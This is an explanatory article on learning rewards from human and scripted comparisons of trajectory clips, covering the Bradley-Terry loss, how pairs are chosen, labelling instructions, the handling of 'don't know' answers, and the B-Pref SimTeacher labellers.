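# Human and synthetic preference labels in reinforcement learning from trajectory comparisons, and the handling of "don't know" answers

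## How a reward is learned from comparisons of trajectories

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Normally an engineer writes the rule that computes the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Learning from comparisons replaces the written rule with a learned one. Someone watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to predict the reward for each moment, and the program then trains on those predictions.

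The approach is called preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, two terms that Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe as challenging to disentangle in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trace the idea to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. A year later, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli shortened the trajectories being compared to brief clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, but their method inferred the desired behaviour directly instead of learning a reward. Christiano and colleagues learned a reward from comparisons of short clips, and scaled the method up to deep neural networks and paid human contractors.

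The *agent* is the program that acts. At each step it observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an Atari game, where the state is the image on the screen and the ordinary reward is the game score. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into a probability for each possible action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from one run, and a *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, usually one to two seconds long. The *return* of a trajectory or segment is the sum of the rewards along it, in some versions with a discount on later steps. A *comparison* is a question about two segments together with its answer, and the *labeller* is the person or program that answers. The *reward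 model* is the network that learns from these answers and assigns a reward to each step.

### The training loop

The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. The algorithm cuts segments from these and selects pairs for a labeller to compare. The reward model then trains on all the comparisons collected so far, or on a recent window of them, and the policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward. The improved policy produces new trajectories, and the cycle repeats. In Christiano and colleagues' version, these parts run at the same time, so the agent never has to wait for a labeller.

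An untrained policy behaves at random, so the first comparisons show random behaviour. In experiments on simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of all comparisons at this stage. They then reduced the rate of comparisons, reaching half the initial rate after two million steps, which left some comparisons for behaviour that appears only after the agent has learned something.

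Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all the comparisons first and trained afterwards. A reward model that has seen only early behaviour captures only part of the task, and a policy that maximises this part can behave strangely. In the video game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Collecting new comparisons during training lets the labeller mark such behaviour down once it appears.

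Because the reward model is constantly refitted, the policy is trained on a reward that keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with this. PEBBLE, a later algorithm that reuses old experience, recomputes the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes, as Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe in *B-Pref*.

### From answers to rewards

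The reward model outputs a number for each step, while the labeller only picks one of two segments. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects them. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over segment 1 and segment 2. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers segment 1 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

The second form depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂, called the *reward gap*. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and the log-odds of preferring segment 1 equal the gap. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The formula also applies to language models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the same logistic function for two outputs to the same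 input, where each output has a single reward instead of a sum over steps.

Training needs a measure of how badly a prediction missed. Christiano and colleagues write each label as a distribution μ over the two segments. A preference for segment 1 is (1, 0), a preference for segment 2 is (0, 1), and a tie is (0.5, 0.5); they leave "don't know" answers out of the data. The loss for one comparison is the cross-entropy between label and prediction,

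loss = −μ(1) log P(1 ≻ 2) − μ(2) log P(2 ≻ 1),

with natural logarithms, and training minimises the total over all comparisons.

Suppose the reward model gives segment 1 a summed reward of 3 and segment 2 a summed reward of 1. The gap is 2, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers segment 1 is 0.88. If the labeller prefers segment 1, the loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13. If the labeller prefers segment 2, the loss is −log 0.12, or 2.13. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 1.13.

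What the network learns from depends on the slope of the loss. Differentiating with respect to the reward gap gives a very short expression:

d(loss) / d(R₁ − R₂) = P(1 ≻ 2) − μ(1).

The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is the predicted probability minus the label, and training moves the gap in the opposite direction. In the example, an agreeing label gives 0.88 − 1 = −0.12, which widens the gap slightly. A disagreeing label gives 0.88 − 0 = 0.88, which narrows the gap and is about seven times as large. A tie gives 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38, which also narrows it. Labels far from the predicted probability therefore change the reward model much more than labels close to it, whether the error is the model's or the labeller's.

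If many labellers judge the same pair, their opposing effects on the reward gap cancel when the predicted probability equals the share of labels favouring segment 1. For example, if 88 out of 100 labels favour segment 1, the gap settles at about 2. If all the labels agree, the gap never settles, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Something other than the labels then has to limit the rewards, and Christiano and colleagues use a penalty on large network weights.

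A label does not show which moment of a segment determined the preference. Because R₁ is an unweighted sum, the predicted reward at each of its steps receives the same gradient, even at steps where nothing relevant happened. The reward model can separate good steps from idle ones only because similar steps appear in many comparisons, sometimes in the preferred segment and sometimes in the other.

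### What the answers leave undetermined

Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine a constant added to the reward of every step, however many comparisons there are. Adding 10 to every step's reward raises the sums over two 25-step segments by 250 each. The gap between the sums stays at 2, so every predicted probability and every loss stays the same.

The scale of the rewards affects the answers, since doubling all rewards turns the gap of 2 into 4 and raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98. But this scale also reflects how consistently the labeller chooses. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, multiply the sums by a constant β that represents how reliably the labeller follows the reward. Only the product of β and the reward affects the probabilities, so large rewards with a careless labeller are indistinguishable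 in the data from small rewards with a careful one.

Reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to the mean and scale of the reward in practice, because engineers tune the size of the learning steps and the incentive to explore for rewards of a certain magnitude. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalise the reward model's output before the policy trains on it, shifting it to a mean of zero and rescaling it to a standard deviation of 1 for the simulated robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. Lee and colleagues instead use a function that keeps the output within fixed bounds.

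*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether ambiguity in a learned reward matters. It groups together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, since even unlimited data cannot distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every function in the group leads to the same result, which for training an agent means the same best policy. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes the best policy. Adding a constant at every step doesn't change it when all runs last equally long, but can when a run may end early, because a positive constant rewards the agent merely for staying alive and a negative one encourages it to finish quickly. Christiano and colleagues said they removed variable-length runs from their tasks because the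 moment of ending leaks information about the task, but the change also makes the added constant harmless.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A thousand segments form 499,500 possible pairs, and each choice between two segments yields at most one bit of information. Most pairs would improve the reward model little, so Christiano and colleagues try to select useful ones with an *ensemble* of three reward models, each trained on a different random resample of the same comparisons. The algorithm draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, predicts the answer to each with all three models, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. An answer to a pair on which the models disagree will correct at least one of them, while they should already agree on pairs that the existing data settle. The policy trains on the average of the three models' normalised outputs.

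A rule that needs less computation uses a single reward model and picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half, where the entropy of the answer is highest. Kaufmann and colleagues object that this confuses two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose three models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and all three predict 0.5 for another. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so its entropy is the same. The models still have something to learn from the first pair, whereas all three predict that the segments in the second are about equally good, and the question is merely hard to answer. Selecting by disagreement picks the first pair. A third criterion, information gain, is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is about 0.35 bits for the first pair and zero for the second.

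In experiments, choosing pairs carefully does not always help. Christiano and colleagues call their own selection rule a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Lee and colleagues, working with a simulated four-legged robot, found that choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy beat random choice, but choosing them for variety did not. Their labellers were programs, so the result doesn't show how well entropy would work with people, who struggle with near-identical clips. The benefit also depends heavily on the task. In one of the four tasks Wilson and colleagues tested, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 chosen ones, while in two others careful choice hardly helped.

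Ensemble disagreement remains the most common uncertainty-based criterion, according to Zhou and Biyik. Instead of training several networks, their method keeps a probability distribution over a small number of directions in which the reward model's parameters can vary, draws as many models from it as needed, and uses them to compute the information gain. They report that it predicts preferences at least as well as the ensembles and other methods they compared it with, using the same number of questions and less computing time.

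### Three kinds of labeller

The loss does not depend on where a label came from. The labeller can be a person, a script or another trained model. A script is a program that uses the task's true reward to answer each comparison. The simplest script, the *scripted oracle*, always picks the segment with the higher true return. A trained model can, for instance, take in images and text and select the clip that better fits a written description of the task. Answers from scripts and models are *synthetic labels*.

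Most of the experiments behind the method use scripts to label comparisons at some point, and the first reason is speed. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and a single experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. That is affordable for one experiment, but research needs many runs because results in reinforcement learning vary a good deal from one run to the next. A benchmark roughly the size of Lee and colleagues', with two algorithms, four tasks, six labellers and ten repetitions, requires 480 runs. Even with only 1,000 comparisons per run, people would spend at least 400 hours watching clips, whereas a script answers instantly and for free. Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five runs for each curve with synthetic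 labels but showed a single run for each curve with human labels.

Scripts also let researchers measure how much of the true reward the agent earns, because the true reward behind a script's labels is known. They cannot measure this when a person supplies the labels, because that person's true reward is unknown. Lee and colleagues divide the true reward earned by the agent trained on comparisons by the true reward earned by an agent trained directly on it. This ratio is the *normalised return*, and a value of 1 means that the agent did as well with comparisons as it would have with the true reward.

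The drawback is that a script can label comparisons only if someone has already written a reward function, and the method is meant for tasks that lack one. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They labeled the comparisons themselves because there was no backflip reward for a script to use.

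## Putting the question to people: clips, instructions and the four answers

A human labeller's answers depend on the clips and instructions they are given. Christiano and colleagues published the instructions they gave their contractors, and later studies have reused parts of them. The contractors did not know the tasks or the learning algorithm. They signed up for a time slot in a spreadsheet, opened a web page and watched pairs of short videos side by side. For each pair, they had to pick the clip "in which better things happen".

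Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score each one because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. To see how this choice affects learning, they also trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward, which a script supplied. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much there. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

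### The instructions

Contractors who compared Atari clips first played the game for five minutes, because a short clip often doesn't show what a game is about. They then read a line or two about good and bad play. In BeamRider, for example, shooting enemy ships is good and getting shot is very bad.

The contractors who compared robot clips got no practice, but their instructions for several robots ranked what to look for. For the one-legged Hopper, the first priority was for the robot's centre to move right, and moving left was worse than not moving. If two clips were roughly tied, contractors were to prefer the one with the higher centre. For the four-legged Ant, the first priority was standing upright, and speed to the right broke ties.

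All contractors had to judge only what they saw in the clip. On Atari this meant ignoring how the agent had got into its situation, such as whether it had more lives or had reached a later level. A label affects every step of a segment equally, so credit for reaching a later level would otherwise go to whatever the agent was doing once it was there.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the instructions went much further. Some participants learned to add up the rewards in a clip as a "score so far", practised on three clips, and then labelled pairs by that score. Answers given this way fit the assumption that preferences follow summed reward. But the score, like a scripted label, can only be computed if someone has already written a reward function.

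Instructions can also determine the shape of the reward. In the Reacher task, a robot arm should keep a green dot close to a red one. The contractors' instructions stated that being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. Suppose the dots are at distance 0 for half of one clip and distance 2 for the other half, and stay at distance 1 throughout a second clip. If the reward is minus the distance, the two clips tie. If it is minus the squared distance, the average penalty is 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, so the second scores higher, as the instructions require.

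Ranked priorities are harder to turn into a reward. Suppose a Hopper labeller treats a 1 cm difference in distance as roughly a tie and a 2 cm difference as decisive. The centre moves 10 cm at a height of 50 cm in clip A, 9 cm at 60 cm in clip B, and 8 cm at 70 cm in clip C. The labeller prefers B to A and C to B on height, but A to C on distance. No reward can reproduce all three answers, although the labeller has followed the instructions perfectly.

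When instructions don't rank the criteria for comparing clips, labellers apply their own priorities. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also told contractors to judge only the visible outcome. In Pong and Breakout, their labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. As a result, the agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

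### The four answers

Christiano and colleagues' contractors answered with the arrow keys. Left and right selected the better clip, up meant "tie" and down meant "can't tell". They were to choose "tie" when the clips "look about the same", and "can't tell" when they did not understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate.

The wording does not cover clips that look different but seem equally good. A contractor could, for example, see equal merit in a BeamRider clip where the agent shoots a ship and narrowly survives and another where it does little. Christiano and colleagues describe a tie elsewhere in their paper as meaning "equally good", which would cover this case, but the contractors' instructions do not use that phrase. A contractor who read the instructions literally might have pressed "can't tell".

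Atari contractors were also asked to avoid answering "can't tell" unless they were truly confused, a request missing from the robot instructions. The request makes sense because each "can't tell" uses paid time and adds nothing to the training data. But it also makes contractors more likely to choose a tie or guess when they are unsure, and the data don't show which ties and preferences were produced this way.

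Christiano and colleagues gave contractors default judgments for some doubtful cases. If an Atari clip begins after the agent has died, the play counts as average, but a clip that shows the death, or might contain a frame of it, counts as definitely bad.

The pendulum task has a more elaborate default. A cart has to keep a pole pointing approximately upwards, but it can carry the pole off the side of the screen. Contractors were to expect many ties between fallen pendulums and many "can't tells" when the pendulum was out of view. But if they could see one pendulum that had not fallen and could not see the other, they were to choose the visible one.

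This produces a preference in some cases where the labeller cannot see one of the pendulums. The reasoning is sound, because an upright pendulum is already doing what the task requires and the hidden one can at best equal it. The label is correct if the hidden pendulum has fallen, but if it is upright, the clips should be tied and the label penalizes a good clip only because of the cart's position.

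Without the default, contractors would probably answer "can't tell" whenever the pendulum was hidden, and the reward model would learn nothing about the area off screen. It would be guessing the reward there, and the agent might get a high predicted reward by leaving the screen. With the default, the agent gets less reward for leaving the screen than for balancing the pendulum in view. The instructions do not cover comparisons between a visible fallen pendulum and a hidden one. By the same reasoning, the hidden one should win because it cannot be worse, but that answer would reward the agent for leaving the screen once the pendulum had fallen.

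### Clip length and answer time

Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips for the robot tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7-second clips for Atari (25 steps). On the robot tasks they also tried comparing single steps, with a script giving the answers, and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to match the results from longer clips. With human labellers, longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip and significantly less helpful per frame. They give no figures for this, but both effects are what one would expect, because a longer clip shows more events and context but still produces only one answer, which has to account for more steps.

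The best clip length also depends on how long people take to answer. With very short clips, labellers needed a while just to understand the situation, so cutting the clip further saved little time. With longer clips, the answer time grew roughly in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to pick the shortest clip in this proportional range. A shorter clip would lose information and save little time, while a longer one would add answer time with every extra frame even though each frame contributed less.

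At three to five seconds per answer, the 700 comparisons for a robot task take 35 to 58 minutes, and the 5,500 for an Atari game would take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. Christiano and colleagues report a maximum of five hours, so their Atari contractors must have averaged about 3.3 seconds per answer, including 1.7 seconds of clips. Ibarz and colleagues counted on 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, so their full schedule of 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours.

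The timing of the answers also matters, because the agent keeps training in the meantime. Christiano and colleagues attribute their agent's irregular progress on the Hopper task to one contractor's departure from the usual labelling schedule. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors labelled a batch of clips about every six hours.

### What a "don't know" can mean

Labellers can have at least five reasons for declining to compare two clips, and each calls for a different remedy.

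The clip may be confusing. Christiano and colleagues suspected this was why their agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert from human labels. More practice or a longer clip might help the labeler.

Something important may be out of view, as with the pendulum, and a different camera angle can help. Other things are not visible from any angle. The original rewards for the simulated robots penalise large forces at the joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because a person watching a video cannot see the forces. Asking the same questions in several views is one way to check whether the view affects the answers. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), participants answered the same 25 questions about robot navigation in virtual reality and in two flat-screen views.

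The clips may be too alike to tell apart. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this problem with *CLARIFY*, a method that looks for pairs people can distinguish. When the researchers answered comparisons themselves, they could decide fewer of them as the difference in true return shrank.

When both clips are bad, people can often still say which is less bad. The Hopper instructions require them to, since standing still is better than moving left. Lee and colleagues' *B-Pref* benchmark instead assumes that a labeller will want to skip a pair if neither clip contains the desired behaviour.

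Finally, the clips may be good in different ways, as when one shows a robot walking faster and the other shows it walking more upright. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call this "conflict" and distinguish it from indifference, where neither option has anything to recommend it. In their example of a runaway trolley, a person is conflicted when choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers, but indifferent when choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. Ranked priorities settle such conflicts in advance. Mu and colleagues' labellers, for instance, judged walking first by stability, then by movement, then by posture.

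Most studies offer a single answer for some or all of these situations. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) took their walking instructions from Christiano and colleagues. They offered "cannot tell" as one of four buttons below the videos and did not tie it to a particular reason.

| Paper | Name of the answer | What it means | Answer for clips that are too alike |
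|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | "can't tell" | The clip is confusing or hard to evaluate, or the event is out of view | Tie |
| Lee and colleagues (*B-Pref*) | skip | Both clips are bad | Tie |
| Mu and colleagues (*CLARIFY*) | "no_cop" | The clips are too alike | "Don't know" |
| Metcalf and colleagues | "cannot tell" | The labeller is unable to answer, for whatever reason | Tie or "don't know", as the labeller sees fit |

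The last column matters most when comparing results. If two clips have nearly the same return, *B-Pref* records a tie and trains on it, while *CLARIFY* records a "don't know" and leaves it out of reward learning. A finding about dropping "don't know" answers in one of these papers is therefore weak evidence about the other. In discussing their results, Lee and colleagues confusingly describe their skipped pairs as "similar behaviors", although their rule skips pairs with low returns whether or not the clips are similar.

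None of the four papers has a separate answer option for clips that are good in different ways. A labeller could mark such a pair "hard to evaluate", call it a tie, or choose a preference that they might reverse the next day.

An answer without a reason is also hard to interpret. In Metcalf and colleagues' first round, "cannot tell" won the vote on 27 of 200 pairs, and they discarded those pairs. The agent had not yet received any information about the task, so its behaviour might have been confusing, uniformly bad or both, and the votes don't show which. Because each pair received the majority's label, "cannot tell" votes in the minority do not appear in the training data.

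### Interfaces with more answers, and with fewer

Some recent studies offer fewer answers. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips using the left and right arrow keys, with the space bar for "equal", which they were asked to avoid. They had no "can't tell" option, but the screen showed each clip's true return to help with ambiguous pairs. Volunteers could still prefer the clip with the lower return, since behaviour that scores well can look clumsy. When they relied on the return to decide, though, their label was in effect a scripted one.

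Removing the option to abstain can bias answers as well as add noise. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), 62 people answered 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney and could choose to flip a coin. Another 60 people had to pick a patient. The results were inconsistent with the idea that undecided people choose at random when forced, so forced answers may lean in a direction that those people would not have endorsed. The coin flip is itself ambiguous, since it suits both someone who considers the patients equally deserving and someone who cannot decide.

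In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting simulated people report conflict and indifference, either separately or as a single answer, substantially reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Indecision is informative because it shows that the two options are close to the point where the preference would switch. Real people might report indecision less reliably than simulated ones, and the questions were about rules for making decisions, not clips of behaviour.

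Asking for a reason is a more direct way to find out what a "don't know" means. In a pilot for *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), people chose between possible research directions. They could abstain if they lacked context, found the options unclear or did not know the field well enough, and 13 of the 108 responses were abstentions. The reported choice rates exclude these, so the reasons did not improve the preference data. A designer could still use them to write a longer description when people lacked context, or to find a different labeller when they lacked expertise.

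Graded answers record how strongly someone prefers an option. Annotators for *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) judged whether a language-model agent should answer directly or first use a tool to get updated information. They could choose either option outright or say that they were uncertain but leaned towards one. The four answers were scored from 0 to 3, and samples with an average score between 0.5 and 2.5 were discarded as too uncertain, leaving 3,016 of 5,592.

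The grades thus filtered out doubtful cases, but without a comparison with plain two-way answers, it is unclear whether they improved on a simple vote. Averaging also loses some of the information in the grades. Two annotators who are certain of opposite answers average 1.5, as do two who are unsure and lean in opposite directions.

An interface can also show more than two clips at a time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts compared groups of robot behaviours in sessions of about two hours, using the familiar tiebreaker, the height of the robot's centre. They rated the interface above pairwise comparison for efficiency and usefulness, and it can collect more preferences in the same time. The study was too small to establish a statistically significant advantage.

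## Building a scripted labeller

Metcalf and colleagues describe the scripted oracle, which always picks the segment with the higher true return, as the most common labeller in research on learning from comparisons. It is unrealistic because it uses information that nobody watching the clips could have.

### What the oracle has that people lack

The oracle always picks the clip with the higher reward, however small the difference. If one clip of a walking robot earns 24.001 and another 24.000, it picks the first, although the two would look identical to a viewer. It makes no errors from fatigue or misreading, and it gives the same answer each time it compares the same pair.

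A scripted labeller also counts every term of the reward, including those a viewer cannot see. If it counted penalties on joint forces, it could prefer the slower of two robots because its joints were under less strain, and no viewer would understand why. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties from their robot tasks. On Atari, they blacked out the score display so that the reward model could not read it, but their oracle's answers still came from the game's reward. In every game except Pong, they also gave the oracle a penalty for the end of an episode, so it could mark down a clip in which the agent lost the game.

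The oracle labels a pair as a tie only when the two sums are exactly equal. Such ties are fairly common on Atari, where many short clips contain no scoring event and both sums are zero. Christiano and colleagues report that ties never made up a large majority of their data, and that they still give the reward model a good deal of information as long as they are not too common. In robot tasks, the reward usually changes with small differences in speed or posture, so exact ties are rare.

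Papers differ on what the oracle does when the sums are equal. Christiano and colleagues and Metcalf and colleagues record a tie, but Lee and colleagues' formula picks the second segment unless the first has a higher sum. This rule hardly matters for the robot tasks in their benchmark, but on Atari it would produce a meaningless preference for every pair of clips in which nothing happened.

### SimTeacher, line by line

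Lee and colleagues built their *B-Pref* benchmark around SimTeacher, an algorithm that starts from the oracle and adds five adjustable departures from it. For each pair of segments, it runs through four steps:

1. It adds up the true reward over each segment. If the larger sum is below the *skip threshold*, it returns no label.
2. If the two sums differ by less than the *equal threshold*, it returns a tie.
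3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random from a Bradley–Terry model with two extra settings, described below.
4. It reverses that preference with a fixed probability ε, the flip rate.

The third step replaces each plain sum with a weighted one, G = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t, where r_t is the true reward at step t and H is the number of steps in the segment. The last step has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. With γ = 1 all steps count equally, while a smaller γ imitates a labeller who mostly remembers how the clip ended. The probability of drawing segment 1 is then

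P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))).

Here β is the reliability constant described earlier, which Lee and colleagues call the *rationality constant*. At β = 0, the script picks either segment with equal probability. As β grows towards infinity, the probability that it picks the segment with the higher sum approaches 1. After the flips in the fourth step, the recorded label favours segment 1 with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)P. With a flip rate of ε = 0.1, this probability stays between 0.1 and 0.9, however large the difference between the segments.

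The order of the steps affects the answers. If two clips are equally hopeless, the script skips them before it checks for a tie. Flips only reverse preferences, so the script never skips a pair or declares a tie by accident, as a person might by pressing the wrong key. The weights that favour the end of the clip apply only in the third step. A script that combined them with skipping would therefore use the whole clip to decide whether to answer, but mainly the end to choose its answer.

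A skip threshold of zero turns skipping off only if rewards are never negative. If the reward were minus the distance to a target, as in the Reacher example above, every sum would be below zero unless the arm stayed exactly on the target, so the script would skip nearly every pair.

Because tasks differ in the scale of their rewards, Lee and colleagues tie both thresholds to the agent's performance:

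threshold = 0.1 × (H / T) × (average return of the current policy),

where T is the number of steps in an episode. This is a tenth of what the current policy earns, on average, over a stretch as long as a segment. In the walking tasks an episode has 1,000 steps, a segment has 50, and each step earns at most 1. A policy with an average return of 600 earns 30 per segment on average, so the threshold is 3.

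This makes the threshold lowest when the behaviour is worst. Early in training, when the policy's average return might be 40, the threshold is only 0.2. The script would then give a preference between two clips that earn 1 and 0.5 out of a possible 50, although a person might well call both useless. Once the average return reaches 600, the script would skip the same pair. Lee and colleagues draw pairs from all the agent's stored experience, so many of the skipped pairs probably show behaviour that the agent has since improved on.

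### One pair, six labellers

*B-Pref* uses six versions of SimTeacher: the oracle, and five labellers that each change one setting. To compare them, suppose the current policy has an average return of 600 and the labeller sees two 50-step clips of a walking robot. In clip A, the robot walks well for 40 steps, earning 0.6 per step, then stumbles for 10 steps, earning 0.2 per step. In clip B, it walks steadily, earning 0.48 per step. The total reward is 26 for clip A and 24 for clip B, a gap of 2.

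| Labeller | Change from the oracle | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A |
| Stoc | β = 1 | A with probability 0.88, B with probability 0.12 |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.1 |
| Skip | Skip threshold of 3 | A, because the larger sum is above 3 |
| Equal | Equal threshold of 3 | Tie, because the gap is below 3 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B |

Myopic is the only labeller certain to get this pair wrong. With γ = 0.9, the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight, so the stumble in clip A outweighs the good walking before it. The weighted sums are 3.4 for clip A and 4.8 for clip B, so Myopic picks clip B. Asking again would not help, because Myopic would give the same answer every time.

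Stoc and Mistake have similar error rates here because the gap is about 2. Stoc would choose the worse clip 45% of the time if the gap were 0.2, and about once in 22,000 answers if it were 10. Mistake would choose it 10% of the time in both cases. The two error rates are equal at a gap of about 2.2, so Stoc makes more errors than Mistake on close pairs and fewer on clear ones.

*B-Pref*'s appendix lists the Mistake labeller with a flip rate of 0, which would make it identical to the oracle. The main text gives 0.1, and the experiments must have used that value, since the two labellers performed differently.

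### Results by labeller

Lee and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO. PrefPPO is their version of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. They used four tasks: making a two-legged robot walk (Walker), making a four-legged robot walk (Quadruped), pressing a button with a robot arm, and sweeping an object into a target with the arm. PEBBLE received at most 2,000 comparisons for a walking task and 20,000 for an arm task. The agents and reward models used measurements such as joint positions, not images.

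Lee and colleagues ran each combination ten times and reported the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. They measured normalised return on the walking tasks and success rate on the arm tasks.

Wrong labels hurt performance the most. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, whose preferences are always correct, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues do not place Myopic in either group. PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most environments, by the widest margins on the arm tasks.

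More surprisingly, Skip and Equal beat the oracle on hard tasks such as Quadruped. Equal may do better because its answers contain information about the size of the gap. The oracle gives the same label whether one clip is slightly better or much better, and a reward model trained on that label keeps widening the predicted gap. In the example above, Equal's tie pulls the predicted gap towards zero, which is closer to the truth if most pairs differ by far more than 2.

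Skip discards pairs of poor clips, although Lee and colleagues describe this result as if Skip discarded pairs of similar clips. Its success therefore gives little evidence about the effect of discarding comparisons between clips that look alike.

The experiment also makes abstention look better than it would with human labellers. Skip and Equal use the true reward to decide when to withhold a preference, so they never skip a good pair or call a tie between clips that differ a lot. People judge by eye and will sometimes get this wrong. Lee and colleagues tested each kind of error at only one strength, so the ranking of errors depends on the settings they chose. A flip rate of 10% did more harm than a 10% skip threshold, but a flip rate of 1% might not have.

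### What no setting captures

SimTeacher's random errors depend at most on the reward gap, while people's errors also depend on what the clip shows. Suppose a human labeller always misjudges one posture, which decides the answer in a tenth of all pairs. The overall error rate is 10%, the same as Mistake's. Mistake gets nine out of ten labels right for every posture, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones. But the human labeller gets every label about that one posture wrong, so the reward model learns the opposite of the correct preference. Methods for tolerating wrong labels therefore have to treat such errors separately.

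The Myopic labeller makes systematic errors, but it weights each step only by its position in the clip. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological research in which people judged an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. A near-fall in the middle of a clip could dominate such a judgement, but Myopic would give it little weight. The paper also considers labellers whose mood depends on what they have already seen, so the same moment can earn different rewards, which no fixed set of weights can reproduce.

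Early and colleagues wrote scripts to model rewards that depend on past events. In one of their tasks, reaching a treasure earns a reward only if the agent has already collected a key, and the agent's current position does not show whether it has. However, their scripts score each trajectory instead of comparing two.

Standards can also change while a person is labelling. In the human study for *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a single video about what the agent could do significantly shifted people's preferences. Someone who thinks a robot can barely stand might prefer a cautious clip, then favour a bolder one after seeing the robot run. The paper recommends showing labellers the agent's current abilities from time to time during training, which would update their standards. SimTeacher's thresholds rise as the agent improves, but they only determine when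 SimTeacher withholds a preference. If it prefers clip A to clip B at the start of training, only random error can make it prefer B later.

*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues) lists other influences on people's answers, including fatigue, distraction, misunderstanding of the task and growing experience. Fatigue makes answers worse over a session and experience can make them better, so a constant flip rate can't represent either effect. Because later comparisons show the agent's later behaviour, a tired labeller's errors would fall mostly on its most advanced behaviour, where few earlier labels could correct them.

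*Straightlining*, which Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues mention, is one of the human habits that are easier to imitate. It means choosing the same answer repeatedly without considering the question. If the clips are randomly assigned to left and right, a labeller who presses the left key without looking is wrong half the time. Doing this on 20% of pairs therefore adds about as many errors as a flip rate of 10%.

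Finally, a person may want something other than what the task reward measures. In the Ant task, Christiano and colleagues' contractors prioritised standing upright, while the oracle's reward included only a simple bonus for it. In the racing game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, even if the agent did not pass it. Both departures from the task reward helped the agent learn. *B-Pref* has no labeller of this kind. It measures success by the task reward, so it could show a benefit from such a labeller only where the labeller's different goal happened to raise that reward.

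### Newer scripts

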